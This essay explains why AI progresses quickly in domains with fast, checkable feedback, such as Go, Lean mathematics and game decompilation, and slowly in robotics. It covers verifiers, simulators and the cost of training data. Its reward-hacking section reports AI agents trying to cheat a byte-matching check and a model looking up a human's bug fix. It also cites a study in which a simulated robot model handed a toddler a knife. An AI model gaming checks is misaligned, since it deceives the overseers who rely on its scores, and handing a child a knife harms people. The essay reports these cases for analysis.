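# Scarce data, missing simulators and the sim-to-real gap as causes of slow AI progress

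## Fast and slow domains, and the explanation under test

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced at very different speeds in different domains, or families of related tasks, such as board games, programming and housework. A program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. More recently, language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, have changed how programmers work and have solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Robots that handle everyday objects have improved much more slowly. A popular explanation is that AI improves quickly where it can practise easily and get a score at once, and slowly where each attempt requires a physical robot, a specialist's judgement or a long wait.

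On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge had worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

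Robotics also progressed quickly that month, by the field's own standards. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra control of two robot arms and 30 tries at each of 16 tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reported an average success rate of 41.2%, against 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months before. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, two tasks that no AI had completed on this test before, including 143 failed tries at the T-shirt.

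Untangling is a fairly good example of what robots can currently do. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 90 simulated physical puzzles, some of which involve untying knots or freeing rings caught on cords. The systems worked from camera images and the robot's own sensors, with a single attempt and no restarts. The system that did best at untangling solved 54% of the untangling puzzles. Over all 90 puzzles, the strongest system, GPT-6 Astra, solved 43%, and four models built specially for robots solved none of the 18 they were tested on. Robots can now untangle some things, at least in simulation, but succeeding about half the time is well short of what most people manage with a drawer of cables. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) describes cable routing and connector insertion in industry, including in data centres, as still largely manual work.

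Whole chores are harder for robots than single steps. A humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at a Beijing competition this year, faster than any human has, yet The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) found no robot system that could reliably do the laundry from basket to ironing board. In a simulated battery-disposal task in *Embodied First Exam* (2026), each of the three strongest AI systems got one battery into the wastebasket and then tipped its robot over. Videos from robot companies often look better than this, but a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, as Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. Repeated trials with a published failure rate are therefore stronger evidence.

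### How a system gets its training signal

Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, until its outputs improve by some measure. The training signal is the information that determines whether each number goes up or down. It can come from recorded examples, labels, or scored trial and error.

Copying is the simplest way to train a model. Language models start this way. The training program hides the next word of an existing text, has the model predict it, and adjusts the model towards the word the writer used. In robotics, people steer a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the arm movements. *PS-DLO* (2026) describes a system for handling ropes and cables that learned from 500 such demonstrations. A hundred of them showed how to untie a knot, with 25 for each of four kinds of knot.

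This process produces a policy, a learned rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. A driver's habit of braking when the light turns amber is a policy in the same sense. After observation *o*, the policy gives action *a* a probability π(a | o). Training raises this probability for the actions the demonstrator took, usually by minimising the sum of −log π(a | o) over all the recorded pairs. Researchers call this imitation learning. The recordings cover only certain objects in certain rooms, so developers may have to record more demonstrations and train again for a new object or room, as 量子位 notes.

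A label is the correct answer attached to an example, like the name under a bird's photograph in a field guide. To train a model on medical scans, developers collect scans with their diagnoses, have the model guess each diagnosis, and adjust it according to how far the guess was from the correct one. The mathematics is close to that of copying, but labels are often harder to obtain than text. People had already written the text on the internet for their own reasons, so developers could simply collect it, whereas someone with the right expertise often has to produce a label.

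Reinforcement learning (RL), or learning by trial and error, does not need examples of the task done well. The system makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score *R*, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely, which raises the expected score E[R]. RL therefore needs an environment where the system can make attempts and a way to score them.

A simulator is a program that stands in for the real task. In a flight simulator, for example, trainee pilots can crash repeatedly as they learn. The robotics company Figure trained a walking robot in a simulator, and said it had gathered years' worth of practice in a few hours.

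A verifier is whatever scores an attempt. A combination padlock is a verifier because it opens only for the right number, and trying a number takes a second. Lean is a verifier for mathematics because it checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). For their puzzles, Wang and colleagues wrote a verifier that lists which states of the simulated world count as success, such as a rope without crossings, and which count as failure, such as a dropped part. An attempt passes if it reaches a success state within the time limit without entering a failure state first.

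A feedback loop consists of attempting a task, scoring the attempt and changing the system in response. When every attempt fails, as all 143 did with the T-shirt, a pass-or-fail score provides nothing to reinforce, because no attempt scored better than any other. Developers get round this by giving partial credit for intermediate steps, or by starting from demonstrations so that the first attempts have some chance of success. XDOF employs people to mark the intermediate steps in its trials by hand.

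Most current systems mix these methods, and some now practise without changing the model's parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each language model practises a household or industrial task five times on a simulated humanoid. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes. This is also a feedback loop, because the practice changes the model's later behaviour through those notes and code.

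### What counts as a stall

A stall is a period of years in which AI stays below skilled humans at a task despite sustained effort. Because the comparison is with people, a domain can improve a good deal and still be in a stall. A stall can also end abruptly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot policies across several benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. On precision tasks, it found no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026, but in the following three months the odds for the leading policy rose 21-fold. Across five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. Even so, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

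Household robots are the standard case of a long stall. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of failed forecasts. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst put the real market for personal robots ten years away. In 2005 South Korea's communications minister expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020. These forecasts were about markets, though, which can fail to appear for more than one reason.

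Slow growth in skill, where the system still does the task worse than a skilled person no matter how much anyone will pay, is different from slow adoption, where the system does the task well enough but people hold back from using it because of price, law, habit or distrust.

Only slow growth in skill is a stall, but it is easy to confuse with slow adoption. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with no robot-specific training, put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 tries and a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20. The failures with the puzzle piece show a lack of skill. In another trial, the model put a pen into a pen holder, which took four hours and cost $55. The time is also a matter of skill, since nobody would call a person skilled who needed four hours for this, but the cost is a matter of adoption.

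Adoption can also outpace skill. The French company Gobano reported that its towel-folding robot worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with 99.5% success, at 68% of a human worker's pace. DeGeurin (2026) observes in *Robots are finally folding towels* that a laundry might well buy a robot that is slower than a person but needs no sleep. The same article mentions a home robot that does chores while a person controls it remotely with a virtual-reality headset, so its sales don't show how good its AI is. In San Francisco, households in a pilot scheme can hire a humanoid cleaner for $30 an hour, but experts who spoke to CBS News for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider use to take years.

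### The four premises

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, gives a clear recent version of the explanation. Go, programming and formal mathematics have exact rules, so practice inside a computer is nearly the same thing as the real task. Handling a rope or a half-full glass of wine is different, because nobody can yet simulate such objects well enough to train a robot on them. Lee extends the argument to office work, most of which involves other people, who are harder still to simulate. Spelled out, and widened to cover labels and long waits as well as simulators, the explanation has four premises:

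1. Systems improve with the amount and quality of the examples or scored attempts they receive.
2. Domains differ by orders of magnitude in what these examples and attempts cost and in how fast they arrive.
3. Substitutes, such as simulators or records from elsewhere, lose value when developers carry them over to the real task.
4. This difference explains which domains stall better than any rival explanation does.

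The premise that systems improve with examples and scored attempts would be in doubt if developers multiplied the data for a task and skill did not improve, or if skill jumped without new data. The recent jump in robotics looks a little like the second case. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra turned out to be good at controlling robot arms, although it is not a robot model. A defender of the premise can answer that the model had seen a vast amount of other material, some of which taught spatial reasoning; OpenAI had shown it building three-dimensional models of a house and a car transmission. That may be right, but if any data can count as examples for any task, no observation could contradict the premise, so its defenders need to say beforehand which data they expect to help with which task.

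Whether the time and money needed per attempt differ by orders of magnitude between domains is more a matter of counting. XDOF runs six robot workstations side by side and completes 480 trials a day. At that rate a million attempts would take nearly six years, whereas AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, played millions of games against itself. Scoring also takes more trials as a robot improves. Telling a policy that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, by the usual statistical standards, takes over 400 tries with each, or nearly two days on all six stations for a single task. The roboticist Chris Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck" for this reason. Raw counts could still mislead, because one robot demonstration may teach far more than one game of Go.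 If researchers allowed for that and found that a given gain in skill took similar time and money across domains, the premise would fail. A domain that made no progress despite plentiful, accurate scores that took little time or money to obtain would not contradict this premise, but it would count against another part of the explanation.

Substitutes for real data can be judged by comparing performance in training with performance on the real task. Figure says its walking policy moved from simulation to a physical robot without any changes, so the switch does not always reduce performance. Lee replies that most valuable robot work is less like walking than like hammering, where the simulator also has to get the forces between hand and tool right. If policies trained entirely in simulation began to handle cloth, rope and cluttered kitchens as well in reality as in the simulator, the premise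 would have to be dropped. The same test applies to data recorded on other robots. The Open X-Embodiment project has pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot, and the premise implies that a recording from one robot is less useful to a robot with different hands.

A similar loss can occur between text and action. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested Claude models on everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written version, but one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations when it controlled the robot. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't show how often models would fail in ordinary use, but the premise does predict this kind of drop between settings.

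The last premise makes the explanation a claim about causes, and it does not follow from the others. Data can matter, vary widely in cost and transfer badly, and something else, such as weak perception or unreliable hardware, may still decide which domains stall. The *RoboARC* puzzles are a small example. GPT-6 Astra solved 86% of them, twice its usual share, when it could read the exact state of the simulated world and start over freely. Wang and colleagues also tested it on 15 puzzles that it had solved only with this access. When they gave it only the positions and shapes of the parts, its success rate rose from 24% to 60%. Much of the difficulty on those puzzles was therefore in perceiving the scene, and none of it came from the move to a real robot, because every test ran in the same simulator. The weak perception might itself result from too little visual training, or it might be a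 separate obstacle.

Three findings would count against this premise: two domains with equally fast feedback but very different progress, a stall that ended while the supply of examples and scores stayed the same, or a rival explanation that distinguished fast domains from slow ones with fewer mistakes. For these comparisons to mean much, researchers have to measure the speed and cost of feedback separately from progress. Otherwise they can too easily conclude that a domain's feedback was slow because the domain stalled.

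## What makes feedback fast

Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that a task is easy for an AI system to practise when its environment is resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). Mathematics, programming and puzzles with correct answers meet these conditions, which Karpathy thinks is why AI has improved at them so quickly. Creative and strategic work mostly doesn't, so developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skill from other tasks carries over.

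In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei focuses on scoring and names five properties that help: objective truth (everyone agrees on what a good solution is), speed (checking a solution takes seconds), scalability (a verifier can check many solutions at once), low noise (the score closely follows the quality of the solution) and continuous reward (the score can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them). Wei claims that the more of these properties a task has, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this the "verifier's law". As evidence, Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, though researchers tend to choose benchmarks that are easy to score.

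Merged, the two lists come to five conditions:

1. The system can return to the starting position after each attempt at little cost.
2. Throughput is high. Throughput is the number of scored attempts or examples that developers can gather per day.
3. Latency is low. Latency is the time it takes to get a score for one attempt, however many attempts run side by side.
4. The score is accurate, meaning that good work scores high and bad work scores low by a standard that competent people share.
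5. The score has degrees, so that a near miss counts for more than a hopeless attempt.

Throughput depends on the slower of two steps, making the attempts and scoring them, so speeding up the faster step hardly helps. A robot may need several minutes to fold a T-shirt, but a glance is enough to see whether it succeeded. For essays, scoring is the slower step, since a language model can write one in under a minute and a person may need hours to check the facts.

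Adding machines raises throughput but doesn't reduce latency. One of Wei's examples of a slow check is testing a new diet, which takes years. Suppose each trial takes ten years and researchers run 1,000 trials side by side. They get an average of 100 results a year, but each round has to finish before its results can influence which diets they try next, so they can fit only three rounds into thirty years.

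High throughput can make up for random errors in scores. If a tired judge sometimes marks good work down and sometimes marks bad work up, the errors tend to average out, and collecting four times as many scores halves the random error in the average. But if a judge always prefers longer answers, more scores won't remove that bias, and training will produce longer answers.

### Checkable answers, simulators and stocks of examples

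Chess has a checkable result, a perfect simulator and a large archive of human games. Few domains have all three, and a domain can have any one of them without the others.

People can check whether a T-shirt is folded correctly, but simulators still handle cloth badly, and there is no large archive of recorded folding to learn from. By contrast, a computer can run a new video game exactly, as many times as the developers like, but no program can reliably score whether the game is fun. There is no simulator or agreed scoring method for essays, but libraries and websites hold an enormous number of them.

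An archive of this kind is a stock of existing records, while a flow is new scored experience that a system can generate for itself. A stock can get a system started quickly, but its size is fixed, and a system that only copies it will struggle to get far beyond the people who made it. A flow can continue for as long as someone pays for the computers, and the practice can become harder as the system improves.

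*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, recounts that the Go program AlphaGo first learned from databases of games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play. After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol.

### How AlphaZero practised

AlphaZero extended this method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no examples of human play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a cycle with four parts.

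The first part is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters θ. It takes a board position *s* and produces two outputs, (**p**, *v*) = f_θ(*s*). The vector **p** gives a probability for each possible move. The number *v* is a forecast of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

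Before each move, a tree search runs 800 simulations, each following a line of possible moves from the current position. At every step, the search favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network assigns a high probability and that have led to promising positions so far. It then converts the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, **π**. Because the search looks ahead, **π** is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, **p**.

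AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules determine the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1 and becomes the label for the positions in the game. No person has to judge whether a move was good.

Finally, training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs were:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts. If the network predicted 0.6 and the player won, the penalty is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, but if the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. The second term moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. It has the same form as the loss in imitation learning, but the demonstrator is AlphaZero's own search, not a person. The third term keeps the parameters from growing too large. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better games to learn from.

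| Game | Games played | Hours of training | Games per second | Search time per move | Overtook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 | about 1,360 | 40 ms | Stockfish, after 4 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 | about 560 | 80 ms | Elmo, in under 2 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 | about 170 | 200 ms | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours |

Stockfish was a champion program in chess and Elmo in shogi, and AlphaGo Lee was the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

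Both latency and throughput were excellent. At 40 milliseconds per move, a chess game of 100 moves takes four seconds. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, which produced nearly 15 million games a day in Go, the slowest of the three. This is about 30,000 times XDOF's 480 robot trials a day.

In self-play, a beginner also faces an equally bad beginner and wins some of the time, so even random play produces both good and bad results to compare. As AlphaZero improves, its opponent improves too, and the games stay about as hard as before. Folding a T-shirt has no opponent to match the difficulty to the robot's skill, so a robot that cannot yet do it may produce only bad results.

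### Comparing attempts in groups

In the nine years since AlphaZero, much of the work on RL has moved to language models. A language model working on a mathematics problem has no opponent, so developers can have it try the same problem many times and compare the attempts.

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model produces a group of *G* answers to one problem, and a verifier gives each answer a reward *R*. In the pass-or-fail form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the reward is 1 for an answer that matches the correct one and 0 for any other. The training program then calculates an advantage for each answer:

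*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far the model can change in one step.

Suppose one of 64 answers is correct. The mean reward is 1/64, and the correct answer has an advantage of about 7.9, while each wrong answer has about −0.13, so the one correct answer has a large influence. If half the answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. If all 64 are wrong or all are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

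If a model's attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *n* attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 2%, 64 attempts contain at least one success about 73% of the time. At 0.1%, that falls to about 6%, and the model would need nearly 1,300 attempts to reach 73% again. On XDOF's workstations, that many attempts at a single task would take almost three days.

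Practice therefore needs some starting skill. Language models get theirs from human text, which is one reason a large stock of it matters even in domains with an excellent verifier.

People who build training tasks work with similar numbers. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that sell RL tasks. Several wanted tasks on which the current model succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks that the model can't do yet, because it may become able to do them as it improves, and dropping tasks once the model passes them about 70% of the time. Selecting tasks by hand in this way gives the model problems at the right level, which AlphaZero got automatically from its opponent.

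Comparing attempts in groups also takes many attempts. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, developers often run this method with far more attempts per problem than older methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. The extra attempts take more computing for a language model, but for a robot they take more hours of robot time, and someone has to put the T-shirt back after each one.

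### Proofs that a program can check

In formal mathematics, Lean can supply the reward. A model writes a proof in Lean, which either accepts it or reports where it fails. The model can use the report to revise the proof, and developers can use the verdict to train the model. No simulator is needed because the proof is already text on a computer. Checking a proof also takes far less time than discovering one.

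AI has progressed very fast in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how people were mocking language models a few years ago because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By December 2026, AI was superhuman at solving open problems.

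The largest single batch came from OpenAI on 6 October 2026. It contained 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given its model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). The papers completely solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. One of them proves that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, cannot have a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, so this was a large step towards the full proof that followed six weeks later. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

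It is harder to say how much of this is due to Lean. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, so the model reached most of them without a full formal check of the final proof. Mathematics also has a large stock of textbooks and papers, and many practice problems with known final answers that a simple program can compare with the model's. The results are good evidence that AI can improve very quickly in a domain with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about which kind of check led to the improvement or how much the textbooks and papers contributed.

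Lean's score is about as accurate as a score can be, but it covers only whether a proof establishes its formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, and four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet done this. They saw little room for error for the zeta function, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition from Lean's standard mathematical library. Longer statements with newly written definitions leave more room for mistakes.

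A correct proof may also lack other qualities that mathematicians value, such as clarity. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects the ideas in the 372 papers to lead to many kinds of new work, some of it practical, if and when human mathematicians understand them. Lean cannot score how easy a proof is to understand, so training only against Lean would not reward a model for writing clearly.

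### Rebuilding the source code of video games

Hobbyists who rebuild old video games have a check that is almost as strict. Programmers write a game in source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine code, which the computer runs. Companies usually sell only the machine code. In matching decompilation, someone writes new source code that must compile to the same machine code as the original, byte for byte.

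An AI agent can write a piece of code, compile it, compare the bytes and try again for hours without supervision. A game consists of thousands of functions, or small units of code. Each function passes if it matches and fails if it doesn't, and the share that passes gives a graded score for the whole game. Wei makes the same point about benchmarks, where averaging many pass-or-fail results produces a continuous reward.

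The website decomp.dev tracked projects to reverse-engineer video games. Its pseudonymous administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that the site announced its closure on 15 October because AI had made the work so easy that its community had broken down. Maurice Heumann, a developer, used AI agents to rebuild a 2009 Call of Duty game in three months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 99% of the game's functions are now present and 83% match the original.

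Volunteers had used the byte-for-byte check for years before AI agents were good at decompilation, so the check alone can't explain the sudden progress. The models also had to become skilled enough to use it. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* adds that many of the recent successes built on five or six years of human work, which AI then finished, and that the tools for taking programs apart had also improved. Results also vary under the same check. In gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, a developer reports that an AI pipeline matched 74% of a set of test functions, but the project then reached 51% on a complete 2001 game with unusually large functions.

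Decompilation also shows that a fast check is useful without any training. Heumann's agents used such a check to find the right code for one game, and the underlying model could stay the same throughout. Wei similarly describes Google's AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check. It proposes and tests solutions to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. The solution doesn't need to be useful for any other problem, because nobody had solved this one.

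### Scores that mislead

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. Heumann ran into it during his project. After a month, the agents had produced code that ran but did the wrong things, so he added the byte-for-byte check. The agents then tried to cheat the check before they started matching the original.

Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. In one of their examples, the model has to fix a bug in a program. If the developers forget to remove a record of later changes from the project's files, the model can look up a human programmer's fix. The tests pass, but the model has practised looking up answers instead of fixing bugs. Models have become better at avoiding such tricks, but a task still needs many rounds of revision before its score is reliable.

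Small errors in a verifier matter most when the task is hard. Suppose a verifier passes every correct answer and 1% of incorrect ones. If the model is right half the time, 99% of the answers that pass are correct. If the model is right 2% of the time, only 67% are. At a success rate of 0.1%, the share falls to 9%, and training mostly reinforces mistakes. A check that works well on easy problems can therefore become useless on hard ones, where developers most want the model to improve.

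The error rate may also rise above 1%. Training makes whatever passed more likely, so if a trick passes more often than honest work, the model will use the trick more and more, and higher throughput will speed this up.

People can also spoil a score without training a model on it. On decomp.dev, the percentage of a game that contributors had rebuilt used to reflect human effort, and watching it rise kept them motivated. The administrator complained that AI users had turned it into a "hollow numbers game". The percentage still measured how much code matched, but it no longer reflected the effort that the community cared about.

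### When checking is harder than producing

All of this works best when checking an answer is easier than producing one. Checking a sudoku, for example, is much quicker than solving it. But Wei also gives examples where checking is as hard as producing the answer, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a diet that someone invents in a few seconds would take years to test.

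Developers can sometimes do the hard part of the checking in advance. Once someone has written an answer key or a good set of tests, a program can quickly score any number of attempts. But experts have to repeat this work for each new kind of task, often at a cost of hundreds of dollars or more per task.

A more general objection, from computer science, is that examples can be easy to produce but impossible to check in general. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. The usual answer is that a verifier doesn't have to handle arbitrary programs. It can require a proof that the program stops, and reject any submission whose proof it can't check. Lean similarly only has to check whether the proof it is given is valid, without having to find out whether the theorem is true.

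This works well for mathematics and parts of programming. It helps less with diets, because nobody can attach a proof that eating only bison and broccoli will prevent heart disease. It also works better for showing that a fault exists than for showing that there are none. If someone points out a security hole in a program, another programmer can usually confirm it quickly. Confirming that a program has no holes requires considering everything an attacker might try, and tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Developers can have a second AI system search for faults, since a person can check each one it reports, but if it finds nothing, the program may be safe or the search may have been too weak.

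## What one training example costs

Several people whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that AI companies pay $200 to $2,000 each for most RL tasks, which are practice tasks that a program can score. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, though this is rare. Labs pay four or five times as much for a task if the seller can't also offer it to competitors.

Agents also need somewhere to practise office tasks. An agent practising on a real shopping site would place real orders, and some companies, including Amazon, try to keep AI agents out. Developers therefore buy copies of websites. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put the usual price at about $20,000 per copy and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack, a workplace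 messaging program. Developers can use one copy for hundreds of tasks and reuse it for later models. If they used the Slack copy for 300 tasks, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each.

Coding tasks are cheaper when a program can extract them from work that people have already done. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a proposed change to a program often comes with tests. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 such proposals. It kept a proposal only if at least one test failed before the change, the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the proposals. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Developers can also have a language model put bugs into working programs and keep each bug that makes a test fail.

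### Recording robots at work

Robotics has no public archive comparable to GitHub or the web. For years, developers have mostly relied on teleoperation, which means recording robots while people steer them. The recordings match what the robot's own arms and hands can do, but Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work hard to record. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Even a cheap station, with a robot and its controls, costs about $20,000, according to *HumanScale* (2026).

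An hour of recordings takes much more than an hour of work. For *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators spent four eight-hour days on 600 demonstrations. Because they also had to prepare, take breaks and put the objects back each time, they produced 24 hours of recordings, or one hour for every 2.7 person-hours. The ratio was worse in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), where teleoperation required two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour.

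Prices vary widely with the country and with what the buyer counts. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) estimates that the labour for one usable hour costs about $290 in North America (range $190 to $520), excluding the robot and the room. A Chinese supplier quoted the same team 800 yuan ($117) for everything, which fits the market range of 500 to 1,000 yuan given by 喻 (2026) in *具身数采隐性账本高昂*. Wages are a small part of the Chinese price. *what a robot hour actually costs* puts them at 21 to 26 yuan per hour of a shift, so even four hours of work per recorded hour would come to only about 100 yuan. *SUN* (2026) assumes $7.25 per hour of teleoperation, a fortieth of the North American estimate, and counts only the time spent actively recording. Whether another method looks cheaper than teleoperation can therefore depend on which figure a researcher uses.

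Robots can also practise without anyone steering them. In 2016 Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms pick objects out of bins for two months, and they made over 800,000 attempts. This was feasible because a grasp takes seconds and the robot can check whether it is holding something. More recent systems still use people, but fewer of them. In *Zetta-RSR*, one operator supervised four robots at once. Starting from 300 demonstrations, the team reached 1,500 recordings with 38 or 39 person-hours in total, compared with 64 for the original 600. That total excludes the time spent setting up a simulator that produced some of the 1,500, which the team didn't log.

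### Recording people instead

Recording a person with a head-mounted camera costs much less than having a person operate a robot. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a Chinese clothing factory that pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan (about $1.50) an hour to wear the cameras while they do their normal jobs. Many of them don't know where the videos go. A Rest of World article on Scroll.in describes a woman in her fifties who films herself doing chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour.

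Preparing video for training may cost more than recording it. Someone has to cut the video into separate actions and describe each one, because models can't yet work out cause and effect from hours of uncut footage. Li Yonglu, an AI researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told 喻 that first-person video costs as little as 40 to 50 yuan an hour to record and about as much again to process. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) reports a much higher estimate from an unnamed industry expert, 500 to 700 yuan for preparation compared with 100 for recording. The estimates may differ because some customers ask for more detail than others. At the higher estimate, video of people costs about as much as teleoperation.

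Figure runs the best-documented programme of this kind. Its app, Index, pays people to film themselves cooking, cleaning or working. Figure's *Introducing Index*, published in August 2026, reported 16 million videos and $15 million in payments, or a little under a dollar per video. 易 reports that the total had reached 37.5 million videos by October. Figure has committed over $1 billion to data and computing for the following year, but it hasn't said how much will go to data. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports a claim by the start-up Memories.ai that its network had recorded over a million hours in a month.

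These videos can show a hand lifting a cup, but not how hard the fingers press or which motor commands would make a metal gripper do the same. Rick Zhuang of the chip company Nvidia told Shao that human video is most useful alongside robot demonstrations and simulation. *HumanScale*, however, argues that human video can work better than recordings from real robots for the first stage of training.

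### Simulated hours

Collecting data in a simulator doesn't require buying a robot or tidying up. *PyRUA-DataFarm* replaces the human operator with a language model. It puts the cost, including computer rental, at $107 for the first hour of data for a task and $81 for each further hour. These figures are well below the North American labour cost but not far below the Chinese quote.

Simulation has a clearer advantage in speed. *BioAgent-World* (2026) collected 2,200 accepted recordings of 11 skills by each method. Simulation took 7.5 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs) and about three hours of human work, while teleoperation took 36.8 hours with two people on duty throughout. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) likewise finds simulation about five times as fast, and estimates that one GPU can generate 500 demonstrations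 in three hours. At the $0.51 per GPU-hour that *SUN* assumes, those 500 would cost about $1.50. This excludes the work of building the simulated task, which accounts for much of the cost.

Developers can also multiply human demonstrations. For *RoboCasa365* (2026), people recorded 100 demonstrations of each task in a simulated kitchen. For 60 of the simpler tasks, a program expanded each set of 100 to 10,000. The resulting 600,000 demonstrations are all variations on 6,000 human ones.

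### The prices side by side

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists ABC-130K, a collection of 3,591 hours of recordings from real robots. Companies have more, and *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) puts the data behind popular robot models at tens of thousands of hours. Text is far more plentiful. Potter cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the accessible stock of good text is about 300 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

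| One example | Price | Time to obtain | How many at once | A large collection | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play game of chess | | about 4 seconds | about 5,000 | 44 million games | Silver and colleagues, 2017 |
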